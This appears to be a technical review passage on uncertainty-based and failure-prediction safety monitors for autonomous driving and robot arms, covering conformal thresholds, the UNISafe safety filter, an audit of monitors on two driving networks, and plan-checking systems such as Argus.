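S-QUBED needs 100 videos per prompt, which rules it out for use in a moving car. It would also wrongly count the unpredictability of ordinary traffic as a gap in the model's knowledge, since another driver may go either way at a junction however precisely the prompt describes it.

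### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Turning a confidence map into an alarm requires a threshold, which the probe's training does not determine. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) set it with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to choose a threshold that bounds the false-alarm rate.

Ward and colleagues' world model monitors a two-armed robot and was trained only on successful runs. It works on latents from an existing NVIDIA encoder, so it has only about 570,000 trainable parameters. For each number in the next latent, it predicts a mean and a standard deviation. The uncertainty score is the average of these standard deviations. Ward and colleagues smooth this score over time and use its highest value as the score for the run.

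Suppose an engineer has such scores for 199 familiar runs not used in training, and wants at most 5% of future familiar runs to trigger a false alarm. The next familiar run adds a 200th score. If the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, and no scores tie, then the new run's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200.

Let the threshold be the 190th smallest of the 199 held-out scores. The new run exceeds it only if at least 190 held-out runs scored lower, which puts the new run at rank 191 or above. Ten of the 200 ranks meet that condition, and 10/200 is 5%. For n held-out runs and a false-alarm limit α, the position of the threshold is

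k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 199 and α = 0.05, this is 200 × 0.95 = 190.

The derivation assumes nothing about the world model, so the false-alarm limit holds even if a poor model gives uninformative scores. But if there are too few runs, k exceeds n and no held-out score is high enough to serve as the threshold. Only an alarm that never sounds then satisfies the limit. A 5% limit therefore needs at least 19 runs, and a limit of one false alarm in 10,000 runs needs at least 9,999.

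The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over possible sets of held-out runs. An engineer has only one set, and an unlucky set makes the threshold too low. With 199 runs, the false-alarm rate for a given threshold has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so a true rate of 7% would not be unusual.

### Results on block pushing and cable handling

In the simulated task Push-T, a learned policy pushes a T-shaped block into a matching slot. Ward and colleagues trained the world model on 1,028 successful runs and tested it on 512 more. They also tested it on 2,048 runs that they made fail by recolouring the block orange or green, halving its friction or removing friction. Their histograms show that uncertainty, relative to a 90% conformal threshold, was generally higher after each change. They don't report detection rates for this task or compare their method with any other on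 it.

The second test used real recordings of a robot plugging in cables in a data centre, where the usual failure is a dropped cable. Ward and colleagues used 83 successful runs for training and validation, seven to set the threshold, and another seven successful runs and nine failures for the test. They set a false-alarm limit of 15% and repeated the split between threshold and test runs 32 times. The table gives the average results as percentages.

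| Score | Successful runs passed | Failures caught | All runs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's uncertainty | 87.9 | 95.1 | 92.0 |
| World model's prediction error | 88.3 | 87.5 | 87.9 |
| Likelihood under another generative model (logpZO) | 86.8 | 91.3 | 89.3 |
| Distance to the nearest successful latent | 80.7 | 55.2 | 66.4 |
| Autoencoder's reconstruction error | 80.6 | 45.8 | 61.0 |
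| Distance to a cluster centre | 66.9 | 34.4 | 48.6 |
| Smoothness of the movement | 64.7 | 25.3 | 42.6 |
| Random numbers | 55.3 | 25.7 | 38.7 |

The learned scores that model how latents are distributed clearly beat the simple ones, but the ranking among the best scores is much less certain. The uncertainty score caught 3.8 percentage points more failures than logpZO, but with nine failures, that difference is about a third of one run. The uncertainty score's small size is a clearer advantage, since logpZO has roughly 10 million parameters.

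Prediction error, a form of surprise, did slightly worse than uncertainty. Ward and colleagues suspect that a prediction can match the outcome by luck even when the input is strange. The UMAD experiments found the opposite. In those experiments, measuring uncertainty by comparing predictions only with each other was no better than chance at finding strange objects. Which signal is better probably depends on whether the anomaly disturbs the motion or is only present in the image.

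It is also surprising that the uncertainty score worked at all, because it comes from a single model whose training doesn't force its standard deviations to grow on unfamiliar inputs. They grew with dropped cables and slippery blocks, but they might stay small with other kinds of novelty.

In a recorded failure that Ward and colleagues show in detail, the model's uncertainty rose sharply before the cable fell, which is what a safeguard needs. But it also rose during ordinary attempts to grasp a cable, which were rare in the training data, and decreased when the robot was holding nothing. The score partly follows the difficulty of the task, so a driving version might rise at every motorway merge.

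The false-alarm limit did not hold for every score. Random numbers, which ignore the cameras, flagged 44.7% of successful runs, about three times the limit. Ward and colleagues attribute such mismatches to the small number of runs. With only seven runs, a 15% limit calls for position ⌈8 × 0.85⌉ = 7, the highest score, which gives an expected false-alarm rate of 1/8, or 12.5%. An engineer who takes the 85% point of the seven scores without this small-sample correction might choose the sixth, which raises the expected rate to 2/8, or 25%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a similar failure detector, omits the correction and therefore describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

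### The limits of the guarantee

Used this way, conformal prediction limits the false-alarm rate, averaged over runs like the held-out ones, but does not limit misses. Given enough held-out runs, a monitor that scores each run with a random number meets the 5% limit and still misses 95% of unfamiliar scenes. Showing that a monitor catches dangerous scenes therefore requires testing it on them.

An engineer can bound the rate at which a monitor misses danger by calibrating it on dangerous examples. Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in the simulator CARLA in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. Their monitor, a vision-language model that answers questions about images, judges a camera image with the planned path drawn on it. They set one threshold from paths that led to a collision within 2.5 seconds and another from paths that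 did not, aiming to catch 90% of collisions. With two underlying models, the monitor caught 89.6% and 88.4%, compared with 4.6% and 39.1% without calibration.

This came with false alarms on 51.8% and 44.5% of the safe paths. A car that slowed down for half of its safe plans would be useless. The bound also covers only hazards that resemble the calibration examples. Marques and colleagues tested scenarios that the monitor had not seen, but they came from the same three families: hard braking, pedestrians on the road and a wall. There are no calibration examples for a hazard nobody has thought of, which is the case an unfamiliar-scene monitor is meant to cover.

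The other problem is that driving data are unlikely to be exchangeable. Successive frames of one drive show nearly the same scene, so 199 frames from a sunny motorway trip amount to little more than one observation. If the next trip is in rain, every frame may exceed the threshold. A per-frame limit on false alarms is also too loose to be useful. At ten frames per second, a ten-minute drive has 6,000 frames, so a 5% rate allows an average of 300 false alarms.

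Ward and colleagues deal with this by giving each run a single score, so that only whole runs have to be exchangeable. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) applies the same idea to cars. It certifies a minimum distance to other road users and scores each driving session by the planner's largest overestimate of that distance. Frames within a session may then depend on each other in any way. On 300 sessions of nuPlan, a collection of real drives, the certified distance held in 93.3% to 96.7% of held-out sessions, against a target of 90%. However, each session contributed only one planning moment, so the experiment did not test the step that handles dependent frames.

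Whole drives are exchangeable only while conditions stay the same. Ward and colleagues list worn hardware, drifting sensors, different operators and changed surroundings as reasons the held-out runs may stop representing the runs in service. For a fleet of cars, winter, a new city or any software update could have the same effect. After such a change, the engineer would have to collect new drives and set the threshold again, and the stated false-alarm rate would not be guaranteed until then.

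### Evidence from driving recordings

C3 and the conformal monitor of Ward and colleagues both come from work on robot arms, and neither appears to have a published replication on driving data. In a toy kitchen, the camera is fixed and the arm causes most of the motion, while a driving camera moves through a scene full of people making their own decisions. The test on cable recordings also did not involve a learned policy, because a technician was steering the robot remotely.

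*DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of driving video, though it examined the spread of sampled futures instead of confidence that a model was trained to report. It used the same argument about ranks. If a model's futures follow the real distribution, the real outcome is exchangeable with 16 sampled ones and is equally likely to take any of the 17 ranks. The real outcome should therefore lie below or above all 16 samples in 2/17 of cases, or 11.8%.

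Liu and colleagues fixed their analysis in advance and tested eleven video models on 200 recorded driving scenes, comparing 16 sampled futures per scene with the real outcome on quantities such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. The real outcome fell outside the range of the 16 samples in 28% to 61% of cases, depending on the model, so every model underestimated its uncertainty. For Vista, which received only the last frame, the rate was 51%, and its samples were on average about half as far from each other as from the real outcome. In one scene, the vehicle ahead braked, but none of the 16 futures from Orbis 2, the best-ranked model, showed it braking.

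General video models have a similar fault. *CaliBench* (2026) tested six of them on random physical events such as roulette and found that their videos clustered on a few of the possible outcomes.

An alarm can still work when the spread is too narrow, as long as it is too narrow by the same proportion in every scene. If every scene's spread were half of what it should be, the ranking of scenes would stay the same and a conformal threshold would settle at half the value. If the shortfall varies from scene to scene, a scene with a badly underestimated spread looks familiar. Liu and colleagues also found that some models' samples were centred in the wrong place, often because the model started with the wrong value for the car's own speed. Neither sampling variance nor a new threshold would expose an error that all 16 futures share. A trained probe might, since its training penalises confidence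 in futures that turn out wrong, but only if the recordings contain enough errors of that kind.

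## UNISafe: turning an uncertainty estimate into a restraint on the policy

Most of the monitors described so far produce a score and leave the response to another part of the system. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, build the score into a safety filter, which checks every action a policy proposes and replaces the dangerous ones. Their method, UNISafe, is meant to turn a robot back before it reaches a situation its world model can't predict. They tested it on a simulated vehicle and on robot arms, so the case for using it in traffic rests on analogy.

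### When a braking car can no longer stop

A safety filter lets the policy act until its next action would lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable, then substitutes a safer action. Reachability analysis calculates which states those are.

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall. It can't steer, and it can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If its speed is v metres per second and the wall is d metres away, the distance left over after the hardest possible braking is

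V = d − v²/16

The failure itself is hitting the wall, but the car is already lost once V falls below zero.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Time needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 1.0 s |
| 50 km/h | 12.1 m | 1.7 s |
| 100 km/h | 48.2 m | 3.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 81.5 m | 4.5 s |

Suppose the filter checks the car ten times a second, and the car is travelling at 50 km/h, 13 metres from the wall. V is 0.9 metres, so the car can still stop. If the policy holds its speed, the wall will be 11.6 metres away at the next check and V will be −0.4, so the filter has to brake now. One check earlier, at 14.4 metres, it would have left the policy in control.

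For other systems, engineers define a margin ℓ(s), which is negative when the state s is a failure. The value of a state is then

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′)}

where s′ is the state that follows action a. V(s) is the smallest margin the system will have from now on if it always takes the best action. For the car and the wall, ℓ is the distance d, and this gives the formula above.

The calculation requires a rule for how actions change the state. Physics provides one for a braking car, but not for a camera image. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy therefore replaced the state with a world model's latent. They used reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour by trial and error, to learn both the value and a fallback policy within the model's imagined futures. They computed the margin with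 a classifier trained on labelled failures. This earlier filter, LatentSafe, is the main baseline for UNISafe.

LatentSafe inherits the world model's mistakes. Seo and colleagues show a simulated vehicle entering an obstacle that the training data never covered. In the model's imagined future, the vehicle jumps to a safe place on the far side. A filter that learns from such futures will rate the collision as safe.

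### Treating uncertainty as a failure

To find where the world model's predictions can't be trusted, Seo and colleagues train five or ten small networks to predict the next latent from the current latent and the action. All the networks use latents from one fixed world model. Training several complete world models would take far more computation, and they found it gave less reliable uncertainty estimates.

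Each network predicts a normal distribution. The uncertainty score is a form of ensemble disagreement called the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

where H is an entropy. As with the variances of an ensemble, subtracting the aleatoric part from the total leaves an estimate of the epistemic part. For K networks that predict a single number with means μᵢ and the same variance σ², the score becomes

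u = −log[(1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(−(μᵢ − μⱼ)²/(4σ²))]

Three networks that agree completely score 0. If their means are −3, 0 and +3 and each variance is 0.25, u is 1.10, the highest possible score for three networks. If the means stay the same but each variance is 9, u falls to 0.27, so vague predictions can hide disagreement, as in Robust Imitative Planning.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by conformal prediction on whole runs. They score each held-out run by the 95th percentile of its uncertainty values, or the 90th in the hardware experiment. They chose this over the run's maximum because the maximum gave thresholds that let too many unfamiliar transitions through. But a familiar run can then exceed the threshold for 5% of its length, or 30 seconds of a ten-minute drive, without counting as a false alarm.

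The central step is to count high uncertainty as a failure. If ℓ(z) is the classifier's margin for latent z, the new margin is

ℓ̃ = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where κ is a positive constant. This margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if u exceeds ε. Reinforcement learning then computes the value as before. In the braking example, the edge of the model's knowledge becomes a second wall. A simple alarm would sound when the car reached that edge, while this filter would start braking 48 metres before it at 100 km/h. In use, the filter overrides an action if its uncertainty exceeds ε or if the predicted next state has too low a value.

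### The simulated vehicle

The first experiments used a vehicle shown to the world model in overhead images. The vehicle moves at a constant 1 metre per second and can only turn left, turn right or go straight. Because its motion follows a simple formula, the researchers could compute the true set of unsafe states and compare it with the learned one.

In one test, the forbidden area never appeared in the 1,000 training runs, so it could be detected only through uncertainty. UNISafe correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones, and 97% of its test drives stayed safe. With filters based on the total uncertainty of the ensemble, 94% of drives stayed safe. With a filter that used only the likelihood of the predicted latent, 64% did, probably because the world model's wrong predictions often look familiar.

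Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter detected from 95% to about 43%.

Another test put a round obstacle in the middle and added 50 random runs, some of which hit it. LatentSafe accepted 30% of unsafe states and UNISafe 5%. From 181 difficult starting positions facing the obstacle, the vehicle stayed safe in 63% of drives with LatentSafe and 82% with UNISafe. But LatentSafe did slightly better over all roughly 10,000 possible starts, keeping the vehicle safe in 98% of drives against 97% for UNISafe.

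In this test, UNISafe also used the vehicle's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the picture, because that area was safe but unfamiliar. Without this ground-truth information, which a real car doesn't have, the filter would have treated the safe area as a failure.

UNISafe's advantage over LatentSafe disappeared as the training data improved. With no random runs, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe states) was 50% for LatentSafe, no better than guessing, and 84% for UNISafe. With 500 random runs, both reached 97%. Treating uncertainty as failure is therefore most useful where examples of failure are scarce, as they usually are in driving.

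### Robot arms and unfinished tasks

In a harder simulated task, a robot arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the filters on 3,000 successful and failed runs, then tested them with two policies, one trained through practice in the simulator and the other trained to imitate 200 safe runs. A hard version of the task varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. The table gives the percentages of runs that succeeded, failed or ran out of time.

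| Policy and version | Failed: no filter | Failed: LatentSafe | Failed: UNISafe | Unfinished: no filter | Unfinished: UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised, normal | 41 | 30 | 20 | 1 | 8 |
| Practised, hard | 52 | 49 | 22 | 0 | 14 |
| Imitation, normal | 44 | 51 | 15 | 4 | 28 |
| Imitation, hard | 58 | 62 | 31 | 25 | 31 |

UNISafe had the highest success rate and the fewest failures in every row. The imitation policy, the closer match to a learned driving policy, failed more often with LatentSafe than with no filter. This can happen when an overconfident filter replaces a good action with a bad one.

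The main drawback was slower runs. With the practised policy in the normal version, UNISafe overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for LatentSafe, and the average run grew from 61 steps to 96. With the imitation policy, failures fell by 29 per 100 runs, but successes rose by only 5 and unfinished runs rose by 24. A version of UNISafe that used total uncertainty had slightly fewer failures than the standard one (18% against 20%) but left 28% of runs unfinished. This supports separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, since a filter that reacts to both kinds stops the robot too often.

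Engineers could instead penalise uncertainty while training the policy. A policy trained this way still failed in 63% of normal runs, and UNISafe cut that to 26%. In the hard version, UNISafe cut failures from 95% to 36%.

In the hardware experiment, the arm had to remove a block from a Jenga tower without toppling it. The researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had ended in a collapse. The tower fell in 82% of replays with LatentSafe and 8% with UNISafe, even though they had set LatentSafe to intervene earlier than normal. This is the most impressive result, but because all 50 sequences were failures, the replays can't show how often UNISafe would have interrupted a good attempt.

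### A test by another group

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) compared UNISafe with their own method. They trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as before. UNISafe's score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle, because the networks had all learned the old speed and their predictions agreed.

Seo and colleagues assume there are no unknown disturbances, so their claims for UNISafe don't cover the slippery zone. But black ice is such a disturbance, and a driving safeguard would need to handle it.

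Cao and Bansal's method measures surprise as prediction error, the distance between the predicted latent and the one the encoder infers from the next image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around each new prediction, then evaluates the proposed action by the least safe latent within that radius. In the slippery zone, the error rose at once and the filter steered away in time. Like other methods based on surprise, it reacts only after an error, so it could not keep a car from entering the zone.

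On a simulated arm, Cao and Bansal delayed the camera images or changed the world model's time step. UNISafe then had the fewest failures of all the filters, but it often classed the situation as unfamiliar and stopped tasks without need, leaving the arm stalled. Their results also include a hazard that UNISafe missed.

Some needless refusals may come from the latent itself. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, point out that an encoder can give a safe state and an unsafe one the same latent. If a distant child and a distant litter bin look identical after compression, the filter must slow for both or for neither. Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and actions into cells. Suppose 30 of 100 safe actions share a cell with a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no dangerous action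 must refuse at least those 30. In their navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the least such overlap, and the filter using it refused the fewest safe actions.

Computation time is less of a problem for UNISafe than it was for Vista. Cao and Bansal measured 17 milliseconds per step on a powerful graphics processor, and a car at 50 km/h travels 24 centimetres in that time. A world model detailed enough for traffic would presumably take longer.

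### Fog ahead

UNISafe assumes that the robot is in a familiar, safe state and still has a familiar, safe action available. This is sometimes true in traffic. Suppose a car drives at 100 km/h towards a fog bank, and its training data include fog only at speeds up to 50 km/h. While the car is still in clear air, braking is a familiar action. Braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 145 metres to slow to 50 km/h. If the filter starts braking at least that far from the fog, the car enters it at a speed covered by the training data.

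To do this, the filter must detect, about seven seconds ahead, that the present speed leads into trouble. That is 70 steps at ten steps a second, but UNISafe learned its value function from imagined runs of at most 30 steps. A value function can carry a warning back over more steps than a single run covers, but the world model still has to produce the warning.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, give a reason to doubt that it will. On four simulated control tasks, they studied world models of the kind UNISafe uses. Disagreement between networks was informative about the next step. But over longer imagined runs that began in unfamiliar states, the latents tended to drift back to familiar regions, and the disagreement shrank while the true error stayed large. An imagined drive into fog might similarly turn into an imagined drive in clear air. The filter would then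 not brake until the car was much closer to the fog.

Fog is also an easy case because it doesn't react to the car. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their filter optimises for the expected outcome and ignores the spread around it. If the car ahead has a 90% chance of keeping going (value +1) and a 10% chance of braking hard (value −1), the average is +0.8, and the filter lets the policy follow closely even though it would crash one time in ten.

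### Inside the strange scene

The assumption fails when the car is already in the unfamiliar scene. For example, if a car leaves a tunnel and drives straight into thick smoke, every action, including braking, may have an uncertainty above the threshold. The fallback policy still returns an action, but it learned that action from imagined futures that are no longer reliable.

Seo and colleagues also propose that the robot halt and ask for human help if even the fallback action is too uncertain. They show a Jenga robot that continues when one block changes colour and halts when the scene looks very different, but they report no rates for correct or mistaken halts. A robot arm can usually halt by standing still, but a car at 100 km/h needs 3.5 seconds and 48 metres to stop, in smoke that is unfamiliar to its model and with traffic behind it.

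Stopping may also be wrong, as on a level crossing or, as with the robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco, on a busy street. Suppose engineers label stopping on a level crossing as a known failure with a margin of −1, and driving on through an unfamiliar scene exceeds the uncertainty threshold by 0.5. If κ is 1, driving on has a margin of −0.5 and is the better choice. If κ is 4, its margin is −2 and the filter stops the car. The conformal threshold doesn't determine κ, which in effect sets how bad ignorance is compared with a known danger. The halting rule would stop the car on the crossing in either case, because driving on exceeds the threshold.

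*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) assumes that no fallback is safe everywhere. A delivery drone that lands at the first alarm may come down in trees or on a road. The controller therefore adjusts the normal flight so that a safe landing place is always within reach. The fallback must also work without the learned perception system, using only measurements that remain accurate when that system misinterprets the camera images. UNISafe's fallback, by contrast, uses the same latents as its filter, so an image that causes errors in one is likely to cause errors in the other.

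For a car, the equivalent might be to stay within reach of a hard shoulder and drive slowly enough to stop within the distance that radar shows to be clear. This would reduce the car's speed and freedom on ordinary journeys as well as in strange scenes. It would also rule out some roads, such as long tunnels with nowhere to pull over.

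## An audit of failure monitors on two driving systems

UNISafe treats high uncertainty as a failure. Before putting such a filter in a car, an engineer would want to know whether signals from inside a network predict driving errors better than information that is easier to obtain. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested this on two published driving networks. Monitors that used the networks' internal features predicted errors fairly well, but one that used only the networks' outputs and the car's own state did about as well or better.

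The audit covers three questions. Does a network make larger errors when its internal features are unusual compared with training? Can a probe, a small network trained on labelled errors, predict new errors from those features? Does a monitor that already has the network's outputs improve when it also receives the internal features? The last question determines whether internal access is worth having, because a probe can score well by recovering information that is also available without internal access.

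To measure novelty, Advani and colleagues compress each frame's features to 128 numbers and fit a mixture of normal distributions to the training frames. The novelty score is a new frame's negative log-likelihood under that mixture. Computing it requires no examples of failure, whereas a probe needs many.

### LaneSegNet and the quality of its maps

LaneSegNet draws a map of the nearby lanes from seven camera images. For each frame, the auditors matched the predicted lanes to the real ones and measured the average gap between them. They counted the frame as a failure if the gap exceeded 0.5 metres. The table gives each monitor's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a failed frame above a good one, measured on 4,439 frames.

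| What the monitor used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Novelty of the camera features | 0.679 |
| Novelty of the bird's-eye features | 0.729 |
| Probe on the bird's-eye features | 0.773 |
| Probe on both kinds of feature | 0.780 |
| Predicted lanes only | 0.825 |
| Predicted lanes and both kinds of feature | 0.811 |

Novelty did correlate with error here, but the output monitor outperformed every internal monitor. It received 167 numbers describing the predicted lanes, such as their confidence, curvature and smoothness, and whether any two nearly coincided. Errors are presumably often visible in the map itself, so a monitor can detect them without information about how the network produced the map.

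Adding the internal features changed AUROC by −0.0135, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.035 to +0.008. The interval includes zero, so the features may have made no difference, but a large benefit is unlikely. The auditors also combined the two monitors' scores instead of their inputs. After rejecting the riskiest 40% of frames, they found failures in 23.5% of the remaining frames with the output monitor and 22.9% with the combination.

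The failure measure covers only lanes that the auditors could match, so it excludes lanes that LaneSegNet missed and lanes it detected that don't exist. Those errors could matter more for driving than a line drawn 60 centimetres too far left.

### VAD and its planned paths

VAD is a learned driving policy that plans a path of six points covering the next three seconds. The auditors tested it on recorded drives from nuScenes. Their simple monitor received 24 numbers describing the planned path, the navigation command and the car's own state. The internal probe received 512 numbers from VAD's planning features.

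For the novelty test, a frame failed if VAD's path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's, or if it led to a collision that the human's path avoided. By this definition, 1,606 of 5,119 frames failed. Novelty scores were little or no better than chance at detecting these failures, with an AUROC of 0.500 for the front-camera features and 0.526 for the bird's-eye features. The probe scored 0.844 on the same failures, but it used the planning features, so its lead over novelty comes partly from better input. On LaneSegNet, where a probe and a novelty score both used the bird's-eye features, the gap was much smaller.

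The next table compares the trained monitors under six definitions of failure.

| What counted as a failure | Internal probe | State, command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the human's path over 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| The same, or a new collision | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| More than 1 m to one side after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Heading wrong by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
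| Less than 1 m from another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not given |
| Contact with the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Advani and colleagues found no statistically clear gain from internal access under any of these definitions. The apparent benefit of access also depends heavily on the baseline. In the test that included collisions, the probe of the network's internals scored 0.844, compared with 0.753 for the car's state and command alone and 0.815 for the path and command alone. Either comparison would have looked like evidence for reading the internals, but the full simple monitor scored 0.900.

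If each monitor rejects the fifth of frames it rates riskiest, the failure rate among the remaining frames falls from 31.4% to 20.0% with the probe and to 17.1% with the simple monitor. So about 77% of the frames the probe rejects are failures, compared with 89% for the simple monitor.

VAD computes its 24-number path from the 512 planning features, so a perfect probe could recover the path from them and do at least as well as one given only the path. The path still gave better results, so the audit measures what a small probe can extract from limited data. Advani and colleagues acknowledge that a more elaborate monitor might extract more.

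The choice of recordings may also have helped the simple monitor. Advani and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network that received only the car's own motion planned competitively on nuScenes. Copycat policies arise for the same reason, which is that a car's present motion is often a good predictor of what the driver does next. Where it is a weaker predictor, it may also be less useful for predicting errors.

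### A monitor that sees part of the answer

The auditors used VAD's planned path to compute the average distance in the table's first row. That path is also an input to the simple monitor, so the test is partly circular. Suppose VAD's planned speed is 10% off the driver's. The path's six points are half a second apart, so the average error is the speed error multiplied by 1.75 seconds. At 50 km/h that is 2.4 metres, which counts as a failure, but at 20 km/h it is only 1 metre. A monitor could therefore predict many of these failures from the car's speed alone.

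Much of the disagreement between VAD and the human drivers was about speed or timing, and driving slightly slower than a particular human did is rarely dangerous. After three seconds, VAD was more than 1 metre ahead of or behind the human's position in 79.2% of frames, but more than 1 metre to one side in only 31.5%.

Advani and colleagues therefore added the last two definitions in the table, which depend on information the simple monitor isn't given. One compares VAD's path with the recorded positions of vehicles and pedestrians, and the other with the edges of the road on a map. The simple monitor matched the probe on distance to other road users and beat it on boundary contact, so circularity doesn't explain the whole result. VAD used its cameras to plan the path, so the path may carry some information about the surroundings.

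But every monitor did much worse at predicting close approaches, the definition nearest to physical danger, where AUROC was only about 0.70.

Some of the higher scores are also less impressive than they look. The navigation command alone predicted heading errors with an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns. Among sharply curved paths, all the monitors performed close to chance. A monitor that has learned to recognise turns would warn the car at every junction without identifying which turns will go wrong.

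VAD also never controlled a car in these tests, so its bad plans had no consequences. The auditors describe their measures of clearance and boundary contact as proxies for how safely the policy would drive.

### Why novelty is not failure

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, had already argued that researchers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions, not by whether it finds unfamiliar inputs. They concluded from experiments on common datasets that very good scores on novelty detection can give a false impression of safety and don't identify the monitor that catches errors best. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that networks often misclassify some of their own training examples, which no novelty detector should flag because they are familiar.

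A detector can identify every unfamiliar scene and still miss most of a policy's failures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scenes are unfamiliar, and the policy fails in 20% of those and 2% of the other 950. It then fails 10 times in unfamiliar scenes and 19 times in familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector catches 10 of the 29 failures and also flags 40 scenes in which the policy doesn't fail. Its AUROC is 1 for novelty but 0.65 for failure, even though unfamiliar scenes are ten times as risky.

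Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, measured both abilities on the *Shifts* recordings by attaching two small modules to one trajectory forecaster. One was the density model that De Vita and colleagues later outperformed. It scores novelty much as the audit does. The other was a regression network that learned to predict the size of the forecasting error.

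The density model was better at detecting new cities and weather, though its AUROC was only 56.8%, against 52.3% for the regression network. The regression network was far better at ranking forecasts by their error. On a scale where a random order scores 0% and a perfect order 100%, it scored 88% and the density model 28%, according to the published figures. Wiederer and colleagues conclude that a car needs both modules, since neither is good at the other's task.

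Even accurate information about uncertainty may not make a car safer. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) trained agents by trial and error to drive 150 metres along a straight road in the CARLA simulator. They sometimes deleted nearby cars from the map the agents saw. One agent received a label identifying the exact kind of deletion, which is better information than any real monitor could supply. Another trained with the same deletions but no label.

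The informed agent used the label sensibly in some respects. In one example drive, it dropped back when a car in front was missing from its map and closed the gap to 10–15 metres when only the car behind was missing. Uncertainty about the car behind mattered little to its task, so a monitor that treated both cases alike would have slowed it unnecessarily.

However, with a changing mixture of deletions, the informed agent finished only 33% of its test drives, compared with 58% for the uninformed one. It braked less and followed the car ahead more closely. The reward may explain this. According to the published constants, driving the full distance added between 450 and 750 points, finishing added another 100 and a collision deducted only 50, so the agent had a strong incentive to use better information to drive faster. Grabowsky and colleagues emphasise that the informed agent adapted to its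 situation and was generally faster. They seem to have trained only one agent per condition, so part of the difference may be luck, but the result does not support the idea that giving a car information about what it doesn't know is enough to make it safer.

### Checking the plan for hazards

A monitor meant to prevent crashes can check directly for an approaching one. Argus (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) checks each path that a driving policy proposes. It uses a simple model of vehicle motion to project the car and its neighbours three seconds ahead, enlarges their outlines to allow for error, and tests whether they overlap. It also checks whether the car is about to ignore a stop sign or red light, or has stalled. If a hazard persists over several checks, a rule-based driver takes over until the policy's plans have passed 20 checks in a row.

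Wang and colleagues tested Argus with three policies in CARLA, including a version of VAD. With Argus, VAD's success rate on 220 short routes rose from 17% to 39%, and its collisions fell from 10.7 to 5.2 per kilometre. On 20 longer routes, no policy completed any route, with or without Argus.

Argus intervened before an average of 94% of violations across the three policies, but an average of 36% of its interventions were unnecessary. These policies crashed several times per kilometre. With a policy fit for public roads, a much larger share of the interventions would be unnecessary.

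Argus relies on an accurate picture of the road rather than a measure of novelty. Another learned network produces this picture and accounts for most of the monitor's delay of about 0.37 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 5 metres. If that network fails to recognise an overturned trailer, Argus will not detect a collision with it on the planned path. Its formal safety guarantee assumes accurate perception and covers only the three listed hazards. Wang and colleagues exclude sensor faults from its scope. Argus is therefore strongest when the scene is familiar but the plan is bad, while an unfamiliar-scene detector is meant to help when perception itself may be wrong.

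Another way to check a plan is to compare it with the policy's own explanation. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) studied an NVIDIA driving model that writes a short justification before each path. They judged 100 of 150 justifications reliable. Among those 100 cases, 27% of the paths that contradicted the text were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that matched it. The check is promising, but Yu and colleagues report frequent false alarms. It also lacks a reliable justification in the other 50 cases, usually because the text made a claim about the scene that the images didn't support.

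### The case for novelty detectors

A defender of novelty detection can object that the audit favoured monitors trained on failures. A trained probe learns the kinds of failure in its examples. If most of those failures happen in turns, the probe may learn to recognise turns, as the heading results suggest, and give a low score to a straight road with a mattress on it. The simple monitor has the same weakness because it also learned from labelled failures, whereas a novelty score doesn't depend on them.

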